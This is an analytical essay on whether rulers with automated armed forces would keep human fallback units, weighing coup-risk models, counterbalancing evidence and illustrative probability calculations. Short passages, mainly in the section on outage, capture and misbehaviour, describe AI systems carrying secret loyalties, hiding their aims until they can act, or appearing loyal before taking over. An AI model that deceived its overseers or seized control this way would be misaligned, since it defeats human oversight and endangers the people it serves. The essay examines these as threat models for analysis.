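# Whether rulers with automated forces would keep human units they could not fully control

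## Why do rulers fear their own soldiers, and what would automation change?

An automated force is an army or police force in which machines directed by software do most of the work that armed humans used to do. No country has one yet. The machines would not desert, plot against the ruler or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. They would also share software, networks and suppliers, so a single fault, attack or outage could disable many of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The obvious safeguard is a human fallback unit, a group of armed people kept mainly in case the automated force fails. But soldiers able to hold the capital while the machines are down would also be able to seize it from the ruler.

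The ruler therefore has to choose between machines that obey but may all fail together and humans who may disobey but may still be able to fight if the machines fail. No study seems to have directly tested which one rulers would choose. The relevant research consists of a large literature on coups, some formal models of rulers and armies, and a handful of forecasts about AI. A conclusion based on one of the forecasts deserves less confidence than one based on evidence from eighty years of coups.

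### The danger from soldiers

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the ruler. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a list of coups around the world, count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions, because people outside the state carry them out. It also excludes a president shutting down parliament to stay in office, although some writers on AI call that a coup too.

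Coups are common enough to make the fear a reasonable one. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. More than half of the plots that got as far as an attempt therefore succeeded. (The conspiracies are the shakiest of these numbers, since a plot that nobody discovered leaves no record, and a ruler can invent one to justify a purge.)

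Niger's presidential guard overthrew the elected president in July 2023, which brought a military junta to power, and about three years later it helped the junta survive a mutiny. On 29 August 2026 mutinous soldiers, described as young in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), attacked sites around Niamey, the capital, and state television went off the air for just over an hour. Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, cited a security source who said the guard had pushed the attackers back from the palace, and a diplomatic source who said it had retaken the air base with Russian help.

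A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. It may be less severe than it sounds, because soldiers who overthrow a government then have to face its enemies themselves, as McMahon and Slantchev (2015) formally modeled in *The Guardianship Dilemma*. But soldiers can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by staying in barracks while a crowd or a rebel army overthrows the ruler, as Paine (2022) stressed in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, interviewed in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, observed that in the Arab Spring, regimes fell where the army defected and either survived or slid into civil war where it repressed the protesters.

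Rulers respond with coup-proofing, any measure that makes soldiers less likely to attempt a coup or to succeed at one. One common form is counterbalancing, setting separately commanded armed forces against one another. A counterweight is a force outside the regular military's command that could resist a coup, such as a presidential guard. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, concluded from data on 110 countries that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but can provoke new attempts.

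### The case that automation frees the ruler

This fear exists because rulers have always needed people to do their coercing. Heather Roff, in a 2016 post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, asked what happens if that stops being true. Roff drew on the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who hold that leaders survive by keeping a "winning coalition" of supporters satisfied with money, status or other goods. Enforcers are expensive to keep satisfied, and they can change their minds. Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity, would not need pay or develop grievances. A ruler who had them could use fear to control the rest of the coalition instead of buying its support.

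Roff rightly called these ideas hypothetical. They would come true only if the weapons spread to regimes that cannot build them, the weapons worked reliably, and a state could keep running with officials who are frightened rather than rewarded. Roff granted that institutions consist of people who expect something in return, but answered that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression like this one. That is true, but it doesn't show that such a system would last.

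Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served as a US defence official, asked which regimes would want AI weapons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016). In a 2018 article, he argued that autocracies do not trust their people in the first place, so relying less on humans to fight is "inherently attractive" to them. He made this claim in one sentence, with a footnote to another of his own articles. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, made much the same argument. They expected America's rivals to push military AI hard, partly because Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and partly because totalitarian regimes face a threat from their own armies. They named no regime that had bought autonomous weapons because of that threat.

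Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument at far greater length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around, and that people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders has limited rulers further. AI systems that could do all of this work, and that their builders had made loyal to one person, would remove both limits. A ruler could in time replace even close allies. They do not think AI would be loyal in this way by default. They expect pressure for military systems to follow the law, but worry that a head of state would get around that pressure by invoking commander-in-chief powers, most easily in a crisis when nobody has time for careful vetting.

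Part of their case is historical. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in. The part about machines is a forecast, and it depends on AI that surpasses top human experts and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. There is good evidence that rulers depend on armed people and sometimes fall because of it, but the claim that they would buy machines to escape that dependence is a plausible guess about their motives.

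Full automation might not be necessary. A reader replied to Roff that riot-control robots with remote human operators would already shrink the group a regime must keep loyal. The operators could sit in a few buildings, digital records would show what each of them did, and a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. Remotely operated robots require much less advanced technology than fully automated ones, so they could arrive much sooner.

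Automation might also shift rulers' dependence from soldiers to suppliers. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, described desertion and mutiny as "solved problems when robots predominate", but argued that power then passes to the firms that build and maintain the robots. During the 2026 Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon negotiated over the subscription tier for controlling unmanned munitions, and each drone ended up twice as expensive. Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in Crimean waters. Although a supplier cannot storm a palace, it may be able to stop a whole force at once, which no palace guard can do.

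### Outage, capture and misbehaviour

Automated forces solve the problem of mutiny only while they work for the ruler. They could stop doing so in three ways, and a human unit would have a different job in each case.

In an outage, the machines stop working and nobody else can use them. The cause might be a bad software update, a power cut, a supplier's refusal or deliberate jamming. Severini noted that most of the robotic systems in the Ukraine war need a constant wireless link, and that jamming has become so widespread that both armies now trail fibre-optic cables behind some of their machines, which limits how far and how freely they can move. The human unit would have to hold the important buildings through the failure period, the time between the automated force's breakdown and its repair. It would face only human opponents during that time, but there would also be no machines to stop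 it if it turned on the ruler.

Capture is worse, because the enemy can then use the machines, and human units facing them would have to fight them. Forethought described an attacker with greatly superior hacking ability who disables some military systems and commandeers others. If one developer's AI had designed most of the machines in a hurry, reusing the same software and techniques, a few flaws could give the attacker access to most of them. The enemy could also be domestic. A developer might train a secret loyalty into the systems before the army bought them, so that they passed every inspection but were never loyal to the ruler. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations of AI that hides its aims until it can act on them, though Forethought's analysis judged today's deceptions basic and easy to discover.

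Misbehaviour means that the machines keep running and no enemy controls them, but they do things nobody ordered. A mild case is a weapon that picks the wrong target. The most serious is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Forethought considered a ruler who seizes power with AI systems that only appear loyal, and who rules until those systems take over. An outage is obvious, but misbehaviour might not be, and the ruler could go hours or weeks without knowing it had begun. If the human unit's orders and information came through the same software, the unit might never receive the order to act.

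Armies already deal with jamming and lost links. Mass capture and AI takeover, however, are forecasts that depend on far more automation than any army has.

### How far armies and police have got

About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, as Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The United States uses the Close-In Weapon System, an automated ship-based cannon that shoots down incoming missiles. That job is much narrower than taking a building and deciding which of the people inside to shoot.

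In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade overran Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with gun-carrying ground vehicles and aerial drones, and no Ukrainian was on the battlefield. In Severini's account of the assault, soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere. Both sides in the war have since fielded fully autonomous drones that have killed people, but as of June 2026 humans still predominated on the battlefield. If machines take over the fighting, Severini expects people to move into maintenance, refinement and training. People in those jobs would still work directly with the machines.

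The United States is pushing in the same direction. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reported that the next step would be drones and robots that select their own targets once a human switches them on. The Pentagon was rewriting its policy on such weapons, and a Senate bill called on it to "maximize" the use of AI and autonomous systems while leaving human commanders responsible for the use of force. Foundation, a start-up with a $24 million Pentagon contract, had released a video of its humanlike robot loading a mortar. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said the model was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions, and the robot maker Ryan Gariepy said such systems "fail in unexpected ways." Even so, Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst quoted in TIME's *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026), called the appeal of having humans out of the loop "extremely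 high".

Holding ground may be the last task to be automated. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) revives the American general Matthew Ridgway's 1950s warning against relying on air and naval power, and argues that such shortcuts can leave a gap in control that only large numbers of foot soldiers can fill. A ruler worried about unrest in the capital has the same problem. There is less evidence about policing. In July 2016 the Dallas Police Department used a bomb-disposal robot fitted with an explosive, but a person was steering it, and human officers still do most of the work of arrests, searches and crowd control.

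No one knows how long armies will stay partly automated. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades before war moved too fast for humans to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues instead that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and lists AI-enabled autocracies among the dangers. On the slower timeline, a ruler would spend years with a half-automated army full of officers who could foresee their own replacement. Horowitz observed that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has been hesitant to invest in drones. In a country with a history of coups, officers who objected to being replaced could attempt another.

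This raises two questions. The first is whether a ruler with an automated force would keep the human unit rather than weaken or disband it. The second is whether the unit's power would restrain anyone if it survived. It might not, because the unit's leverage, meaning its ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold help or use force, might last only until the machines came back. Its bargain with the ruler would then face a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

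A check on a ruler is a lasting power to stop or deter abuses. Soldiers could remove the ruler instead of bargaining, but a chance to replace one ruler with another is not such a power. In November 2025 soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power before the election results came out, and their general promised civilian rule within a year. When the year was up, allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reported that the transition was dragging on and political parties were facing repression.

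## When is a human unit worth the coup risk it brings?

Whether a human fallback unit is worth keeping depends on how much protection it gives while the machines are down and how likely it is to turn on the ruler. Nobody seems to have measured either of them, so the calculation that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. It covers a single year and uses five probabilities:

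- f is the chance of a machine failure grave enough to leave the ruler exposed.
- t is the chance that outsiders (rebels, a crowd, a foreign army) topple the ruler during such a failure if there is no human unit.
- t′ is the same chance if there is a unit and it stays loyal.
- d is the chance that the unit seizes power during the failure.
- c is the chance that the unit carries out a successful coup in normal times, while the machines are working.

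Without the unit, the ruler falls with probability f × t. With the unit, there are three ways to fall. The unit may take over in normal times (c). The machines may fail and the unit may take over then (f × d). Or the machines may fail, the unit may stay loyal, and the outsiders may win anyway (f × (1 − d) × t′). If these risks are small, adding them up is accurate enough. The unit is worth keeping when the total comes to less than f × t, which rearranges to:

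f[t − t′ − d(1 − t′)] > c

Inside the bracket, t − t′ is the protection a loyal unit gives, and d(1 − t′) is how much the chance of treachery reduces that protection. In the second term, d is multiplied by 1 − t′ because a coup makes no difference to a ruler whom outsiders would have toppled anyway.

Suppose a grave failure happens once in fifty years on average (f = 0.02). During a failure, outsiders would have an even chance of defeating an unguarded ruler (t = 0.5) and a one-in-five chance of defeating one guarded by a loyal unit (t′ = 0.2). The unit itself would seize power in one failure in ten (d = 0.1). The ruler's yearly risk is then 1% without the unit, and 0.56% plus c with it. So the unit is worth keeping only if c is below 0.44% a year, or about one successful coup in 227 years.

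That standard is hard to meet. The Cline Center has counted an average of nearly six successful coups a year, or close to 4% per country per year in a world of about 150 countries. A unit that dangerous would be worth keeping only if the machines failed gravely about once every six years. The comparison is crude, because coups cluster in a minority of countries and none of those armies was watched by an automated force. But it does show that the chance of machine failure isn't enough by itself to justify keeping a human unit.

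The value of d matters even more. With these numbers, the bracket reaches zero when d is 0.375. Above that, no failure rate justifies keeping the unit, because the soldiers are a bigger danger to the ruler than the outsiders they are supposed to keep out, and more frequent failures would only give them more opportunities to take over.

The calculation treats every way of losing power as equally bad, but a real ruler might not. A ruler who expects the officers to exile him and the crowd to lynch him would tolerate a higher d. The calculation also leaves out soldiers who neither fight nor rebel, the possibility that Paine stressed. With such soldiers, the ruler would face something close to t, so including them would make the unit look worse.

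### Why the danger gathers in the failure

A unit attempting a coup in normal times would have to defeat or get past the automated force. If the machines are strong and obey the ruler, few officers would try and fewer would succeed, so c is close to zero. The condition for keeping the unit is then that d is less than 0.375, regardless of f. How often the machines fail still affects how much the unit is worth, but not whether it is worth anything. Even a ruler whose machines fail once in a thousand years should keep a unit with a low enough d, provided that it costs little to pay and house.

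An ordinary army can attempt a coup at any time, so the ruler must always guard against one. A fallback unit under a strong automated force has very little chance of a coup for years, then a few hours or days in which it may be the strongest armed body in the capital. A spotless record over twenty years would therefore be weak evidence about d, since the soldiers had no opportunity to do anything else.

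The value of c might not fall to zero, because soldiers close enough to protect the ruler during a sudden outage are also close enough to take the ruler hostage when the machines are working. If the machines obey whoever holds the right codes, or the ruler's own voice and face, a dozen guards with access to the ruler might not need to fight the machines. Stationing the unit across town would lower this risk, but the unit would then take longer to arrive when the machines failed, which would raise t′.

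The bigger problem is that the unit might be able to cause a failure. The calculation assumes that f is the same with or without the unit, but soldiers who can cut the power, corrupt an update or bribe a technician can raise it. In the example, a ruler without a unit loses power in half of all grave failures, and a ruler with one loses power in 28% of them. So if the unit raised the failure rate from 2% a year to more than about 3.6%, it would do more harm than good even with c at zero. That threshold is generous to the unit, because it keeps d at 0.1. Soldiers who chose the day of the outage would have plans and accomplices ready, so d might be close to 1 in a failure they caused.

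Prolonging a failure is easier than causing one, and harder to prove. A unit guarding a data centre could keep the engineers out by claiming that the building was not yet secure. Each extra day gives the officers more time to agree among themselves, which raises d, and gives the outsiders more time to organise, which raises t and t′. A ruler would therefore want the fallback unit to have no part in running or repairing the machines. That may be difficult to arrange if people displaced from the fighting move into maintenance, as Severini expects, because the technicians may then be old comrades of the soldiers who stand to gain from a failure.

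Disbanding the unit can itself provoke a coup, because soldiers who learn that their ruler is about to cut their resources have a motive to strike first, as Sudduth (2016) noted in a review of the research in *Coup-proofing and civil war*. Suppose c is 1% a year. Disbanding the unit then lowers the ruler's risk by 0.56 percentage points a year, but if the announcement carries a 5% chance of provoking a successful coup, the yearly reductions take about nine years to offset that initial risk. A ruler who is elderly, or who doesn't expect to last nine years, may keep a unit that a younger one would disband. This one-off risk applies only to existing units, so it is no reason to create a new one.

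### Why a serious enemy might keep the soldiers loyal

So far the value of d has been arbitrary. The best available account of what would determine it is McMahon and Slantchev's formal model, which was written for ordinary armies and does not include automated forces.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him military resources. The general either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Whoever is in charge afterward faces a foreign or domestic threat from outside the government. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. If he stays loyal and survives the threat, he gets a benefit b between 0 and 1, which is higher if he belongs to a group that does well under the current ruler. Attempting a coup also subtracts a fixed amount from what he gets, whether or not it succeeds.

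The odds in each fight depend on relative strength. A general of competence θ with resources m beats an opponent of strength x with probability θm/(θm + x), so equal sides have even odds. The loyal general has one fight, against the outside threat. The disloyal general has two, because he must first beat the ruler's defences and then deal with the same threat himself. That gives two payoffs to compare:

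- staying loyal: b × (chance of beating the threat)
- attempting a coup: (chance of beating the ruler's defences) × (chance of beating the threat) − (cost of the coup)

As the threat grows, the general becomes less likely to survive it, with or without a coup, so the rewards of both choices shrink. The losses from staging a coup do not. Once the threat is large enough, a small chance of ruling the country no longer justifies those losses, and the general stays loyal. McMahon and Slantchev call this a "circling the wagons" effect.

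In the published model the ruler's defences always have a strength of 1, though its results would survive another fixed value. To adapt it to an automated state, let that strength fall from 1 to 0.1 when the machines fail. Give the general resources of 1, competence of 1, a benefit from loyalty of 0.4 and a coup cost of 0.15. (McMahon and Slantchev assume a general more competent than the ruler, so a competence of 1 sits just outside their range. It keeps the arithmetic simple, and the general weighs his options in the same way.)

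| Ruler's defences | Outside threat | Payoff from a coup | Payoff from loyalty | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (machines working) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | stays loyal |
| 0.1 (machines down) | 1 | 0.305 | 0.20 | attempts a coup |
| 0.1 (machines down) | 4 | 0.032 | 0.08 | stays loyal |

While the machines work, the general has only an even chance of beating the ruler, and the coup isn't worth it. When they fail, that chance rises to 91%, and he rebels if the outside threat is moderate. Against a threat of 4, he has only a one-in-five chance of surviving whichever side he is on, so he stays loyal even though the palace is almost undefended. He switches from rebelling to staying loyal at a threat of about 2.4. A partial failure might not make him rebel. Against a threat of 1, he rebels only if the defences fall below about 0.43, so he would narrowly stay loyal if half of them still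 worked.

In this model, then, d changes with the outside threat. It is high in a failure that comes when the country's enemies are weak, and low in one that comes when they are strong. What caused the failure may therefore tell the ruler something about the soldiers. A botched software update is as likely to happen in a quiet week as in any other, and in a quiet week the unit has little to guard against and a good chance of winning. An enemy who jams the machines probably means to attack soon afterwards, and the officers know it. On this reasoning a ruler should fear the unit more after an accident than after an act of war. (A loyal unit isn't the same as a safe ruler, of course. With a threat of 4, the loyal general still loses four times out of five.)

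All of this depends on the threat outlasting the coup. McMahon and Slantchev defend that assumption with two examples. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012 and still had to fight the Tuareg rebellion, and Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 without its conflict with Israel easing. Both examples are convincing, but in each the enemy opposed the state regardless of who ran it. A crowd in the capital may only want the ruler gone. Suppose the threat is 4 while the ruler is in power and would drop to 1 if the general removed him. In the adapted model, the coup is then worth 0.305 to the general and loyalty only 0.08. The large threat that kept the general loyal in the last row of the table now gives him a strong reason to rebel.

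McMahon and Slantchev treat foreign and domestic threats alike. This seems to me the weakest point in applying their model to a fallback unit, since dealing with unrest at home would be one of such a unit's main jobs. They suggest that later work should examine whether the source of the threat matters, and cite the political scientist Michael Desch, who argued in 1999 that civilians control their armies best when the danger is foreign and worst when it is domestic.

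Working machines would also change the table in the ruler's favour. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the ruler's defences against a coup don't help against outsiders. An automated force would fight both, so a general who stayed loyal while it was running would be safer than in the first row. If the machines were later repaired and still obeyed the old ruler's side, a general who had seized the palace would face a third fight, against them. In the second row, a chance of about 23% that the repaired machines would remove him is enough to make loyalty the better choice. If they would instead obey whoever held the palace, he would avoid that fight and gain control of the automated force.

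### What the record of wars and coups can add

Some statistical evidence supports the idea that outside danger restrains soldiers. Arbatli and Arbatli, in *External threats and political survival*, studied disputes between states from 1960 to 2000 and found that a country in a militarised confrontation with another state was about 60% less likely to face a coup attempt. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states.

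These are correlations, and more than one explanation fits them. Talmadge and Piplani argue that a long war closes off many of the ways people plot and carry out coups. According to McMahon and Slantchev, Arbatli and Arbatli think a crisis makes the ruler's promises to the army more believable and rallies the public. McMahon and Slantchev answer that their model would produce the same pattern without either mechanism, which is true but doesn't show that their model is the right one.

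Whether the finding applies to a short failure of the machines depends on which explanation is right. If wars prevent coups because they keep soldiers busy at the front for years, the finding is of little use to a ruler whose machines have been down for a few days and whose human unit is in the capital. If wars prevent coups because officers don't want to inherit a losing war, the finding may apply to a short failure, but only when someone is attacking.

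Other evidence points the opposite way. *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes* reports that countries facing threats to their territory are more likely to come under collegial military rule, or government by a group of officers. It finds no significant link between territorial threats and rule by a single military strongman, and no discernible effect of isolated disputes on collegial rule. It also describes considerable disagreement among scholars about whether foreign threats discipline armies. Some of the conflict may come from measuring different things, since a threat could discourage coup attempts in the short run and still leave officers with more political power in the long run. For a failure lasting days, the findings on coup attempts are more relevant, but they are weak grounds for trusting an armed unit to guard the palace.

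### When the ruler misjudges the threat

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler never suffers a coup if everyone knows how large the outside threat is. The ruler picks the most competent general available, preferably from a group that benefits from the regime, and gives him as large a force as the threat calls for. If a force that large would tempt him to rebel, the ruler gives him a smaller one and accepts a weaker defence against outsiders. The ruler always puts safety from the general first, because hiring a general who is certain to rebel is worse than hiring nobody.

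Real armies do stage coups, so the first version of the model must be missing something, and McMahon and Slantchev think it is information. Soldiers specialise in judging threats and usually know more about them than the ruler does. In the second version, only the general knows whether the threat is small or large, and the ruler has to guess when deciding how many resources to give him. If the ruler is fairly sure that the threat is small, he provides just enough for a small one. The general then stays loyal, but the country is badly exposed if the threat is large. If the ruler is fairly sure that the threat is large, he provides more, though still less than a large threat calls for, because of the chance of a coup. If the threat then turns out to be small, the general uses those resources to take over.

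In the adapted model, a fallback unit would be awkward to design because resources that suit one threat can be wrong for another. With the machines down and defences at 0.1, a general with resources of 0.5 stays loyal when facing a threat of 1, and one with 1.5 stays loyal when facing a threat of 4. If the general with 1.5 faces a threat of only 1, he rebels, because his payoff is 0.41 from rebelling and 0.24 from staying loyal. If the general with 0.5 faces a threat of 4, he stays loyal but has a one-in-nine chance of winning.

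A ruler with an automated force would probably have to guess at threats under worse conditions than most rulers. The unit needs its weapons and training before the machines fail, perhaps decades before, when the ruler can't know who will attack. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that disagreement about threats grows the longer a country is at peace, because every threat is then hypothetical. A fallback unit would spend nearly its whole existence at peace. The failure might also leave the ruler without cameras, drones or intercepts, and the ruler might then have to ask the officers in the streets how large the crowd was. They would know, but they could exaggerate its size to get more weapons or understate it to keep other forces away.

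Disbanding the unit is more attractive than McMahon and Slantchev's model implies, because a ruler with an automated force depends less on soldiers and can be more selective about them. The ruler in the model can't manage without a general. When that ruler faces a threat of 1 or more alone, each unit of military spending costs more than it returns in safety, so the ruler spends nothing and loses. A ruler with an automated force is alone only during a failure, and in the yearly example still has a 50% chance of surviving one.

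### A smaller unit or a duller commander

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler limits the general's resources to suit the threat. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, also expect rulers to limit their armies, but because soldiers may not believe the ruler's promises of pay. In their two-period model, a ruler who can commit to a second-period wage pays soldiers an efficiency wage, meaning pay high enough that they won't risk losing it in a coup. A ruler who can't commit builds an army too small to carry out a coup. No coups happen in either case, which McMahon and Slantchev count against the theory because it can't explain why coups occur.

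An automated force would make the ruler's promise to keep paying human soldiers harder to believe. McMahon and Slantchev doubted a related argument, that soldiers in new democracies stage coups because they expect the elected government to cut the army later. They argued that a government can't disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup gives it a reason to keep paying. That is a fair reply about ordinary armies, but a ruler whose machines are working might well be able to disband a human unit overnight, and the soldiers would know it. Their pay would depend on the ruler's fear of a machine failure that may never happen, so Besley and Robinson's logic points to a small unit.

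The same doubt would make the soldiers more dangerous during a failure. In the adapted model, the benefit of staying loyal depends on how the general expects the ruler to treat him once the machines are working again. Halving that benefit from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the threat needed to keep him loyal during a failure from about 2.4 to about 3.7.

*Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie 2014) points out that Besley and Robinson's model contains a government and an army but no citizens who might revolt. That is a serious omission here, because the unit exists to deal with outsiders. Amegashie adds the citizens and gives a revolt one chance of success if the army fights it and a higher chance if the army doesn't, much like t′ and t. The ruler pays the soldiers not to seize power, and may have to pay them more to fight. Under some conditions the ruler makes only the first payment and risks a revolt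 that the army won't fight.

Amegashie also found that a ruler who can choose the army's strength makes it strong, and that under some conditions a weaker army is paid more than a stronger one. The case for keeping the army small therefore looks weaker once the model includes citizens who may rebel. But in Amegashie's model the citizens can revolt in every period, while a ruler with automated forces would need the soldiers' help only in the rare period when the machines are down. If revolts are a danger only then, the ruler has much less reason to pay for a strong unit all year round, and Besley and Robinson's analysis may fit the case better.

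A ruler could also keep the unit the same size and choose a less able commander. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a ruler relies on a deputy, the vizier, to deal with an enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the enemy is, and therefore when he would gain from betrayal. A less competent one is more loyal and also cheaper. The ruler avoids hiring a complete fool only because a fool can't tell a weak enemy from a strong one and wastes money on both. In a Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them called it a "toy model", good for a rough idea but often impractical for precise estimates.

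McMahon and Slantchev objected that competence in that model does not help to beat the enemy. If it does help, a ruler who hires an incompetent general is more likely to lose to outside enemies. They think the ruler should hire the best general available and control him by limiting his resources, since the ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence.

Replacing a competent commander with a more loyal but inept one can leave a ruler worse off, as the yearly calculation shows. The competent unit in the original example, with t′ at 0.2 and d at 0.1, is worth keeping if c is below 0.44% a year. If its new commander is so devoted that d is zero, but so inept that outsiders beat the unit 40% of the time, the limit on c drops to 0.2%. On these numbers, the ruler would benefit from the change only if the competent commander would have seized power in more than a quarter of failures, or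 if the inept one also made a coup in normal times much less likely.

Both sides cite Iraq. Sudduth's review describes Saddam Hussein as promoting officers mainly for loyalty, at times punishing competent ones, and getting a poor army as a result. McMahon and Slantchev reply that he mistook Baath Party membership for a sign of military skill, and replaced many of his commanders when the war with Iran exposed the mistake. To test whether he then got rid of the good ones, they traced the 27 men who served under him in the high command in 1987 and 1988. By 1990 or 1991, 19 had kept their posts or been promoted, two had retired, two had died, and four had dropped out of the record. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he feared generals simply for being able, though McMahon and Slantchev call the evidence only suggestive, and it covers just a few years under one ruler.

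Saddam learned which of his generals were competent only through a long war. The commander of a fallback unit might never fight, so the ruler would have to judge competence from exercises and paperwork. The ruler may therefore choose commanders for loyalty, since a ruler can at least watch whom a commander meets. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin found that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, and that higher stakes push the ruler further towards choosing loyalty over competence. A ruler who had used machines to terrorise the population would have a great deal to lose if the machines stopped working.

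Some rulers might do best without a strong deputy. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working on a model with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which today's deputy can become tomorrow's ruler. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach explained that a ruler too inept to count on winning a fight for power would have to share so much with a deputy to prevent a coup that the deputy wouldn't be worth having. His example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. A very capable ruler can risk having a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could in Turkey.

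A ruler with an automated force would be in Atatürk's position while the machines worked and in Amin's when they stopped. The ruler would have to rely during a failure on the same commander who looked harmless while the machines worked, and would have to appoint that commander before knowing when the failure would come or how long it would last.

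## Could a human unit guard a ruler against the people who control the machines?

So far this report has considered the human unit only as a defense against outsiders while the machines are down. But a ruler whose machines never broke down could still lose power to the people who run them. Commanders give an automated force its missions, operators steer or supervise the machines, programmers write and update the software, and suppliers sell the parts and network access. A general who wants to seize power with human troops has to find soldiers willing to march on the palace, and some of them may refuse or inform on him. If the machines obey anyone with the right codes, a general who has the codes doesn't need willing soldiers, so the obedience that attracts a ruler to machines would also help a usurper.

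This danger could justify keeping armed humans even if f, the yearly chance of a grave machine failure, were zero. Let k be the yearly chance that people in control of the machines try to turn them on the ruler. Let s be their chance of succeeding if there is no human unit, and s′ their chance if there is one. The unit is then worth keeping when:

k(s − s′) > c

Here c is still the unit's own yearly coup risk while the machines work. The formula assumes that the unit does not change k. That may be wrong, since officers have sometimes attempted a coup because the ruler was building up a rival force.

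### A few guards over many operators

The most concrete proposal for such a unit is in the reply to Roff on Duck of Minerva. It suggested that a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. This depends partly on whether the operators are less willing than police officers to sacrifice themselves in a fight, as the reply suggested. If they are, a handful of guards at the door of a control room could put down a mutiny that would take a battalion in an ordinary army.

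But guards who can stop the operators from sending machines to the palace can also force them to send machines there. The guards wouldn't need to know how to run the system, because they could make the operators run it at gunpoint. A unit stationed in the control room doesn't have to defeat the automated force, so its c could be well above zero, and a very small number of people would be enough.

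Niger's presidential guard protected Mohamed Bazoum in March 2021, when it put down an attempted coup two days before his inauguration, but it overthrew him in 2023. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the guard both times and had done so since 2011, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). Bazoum's home was inside the guard's base, so Tchiani could detain him there without a battle.

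Guards are much less useful against programmers. A guard can see an operator leave a desk or refuse an order, but can't see that a line of code will make the machines obey somebody else next year. According to the reply to Roff, cryptographic methods are an interesting way to regulate who may give commands to automated security forces, but overseeing the programming of very powerful AI would probably be really difficult. The ruler would need other programmers to check the code, and would then have to trust them. Guards could arrest a disloyal programmer once somebody else had found the evidence.

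### How much counterweights help

Nobody has seen a human unit try to stop a coup by the controllers of an automated army. The nearest evidence is how counterweight forces have performed against coups by ordinary soldiers.

Much of the evidence comes from De Bruin, whose 2021 paper *Mapping coercive institutions* describes a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. The dataset records how each force was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. Those details matter because a police force with no heavy weapons, or one stationed far from the capital, can't do much about a coup. De Bruin drew on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and memoirs by coup participants. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to know whether counterbalancing was why they survived.

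De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) used these data and sixteen case studies to find that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed. De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and either coup success or counterbalancing, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, which makes it less likely that rulers who counterbalanced were safe only because their armies were weak. The reviewed book's cases in which counterbalancing affected the outcome come from Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega.

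*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025), a study of 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, gives a rough measure of how much presidential guards help rulers. With other factors held at their medians, plotters had about an 84% chance of success if they caught the ruler and about a 25% chance if they didn't. Their chance of catching the ruler was 56% without a presidential guard and 28% with one.

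Together, these figures imply that a guard lowers a coup's chance of success from about 58% to about 42%. The estimate is crude because it combines results from separate statistical models and assumes that guards help only by preventing the ruler's capture. It may also overstate the benefit, since plotters who are already winning can capture the ruler more easily, which makes capture partly a result of success.

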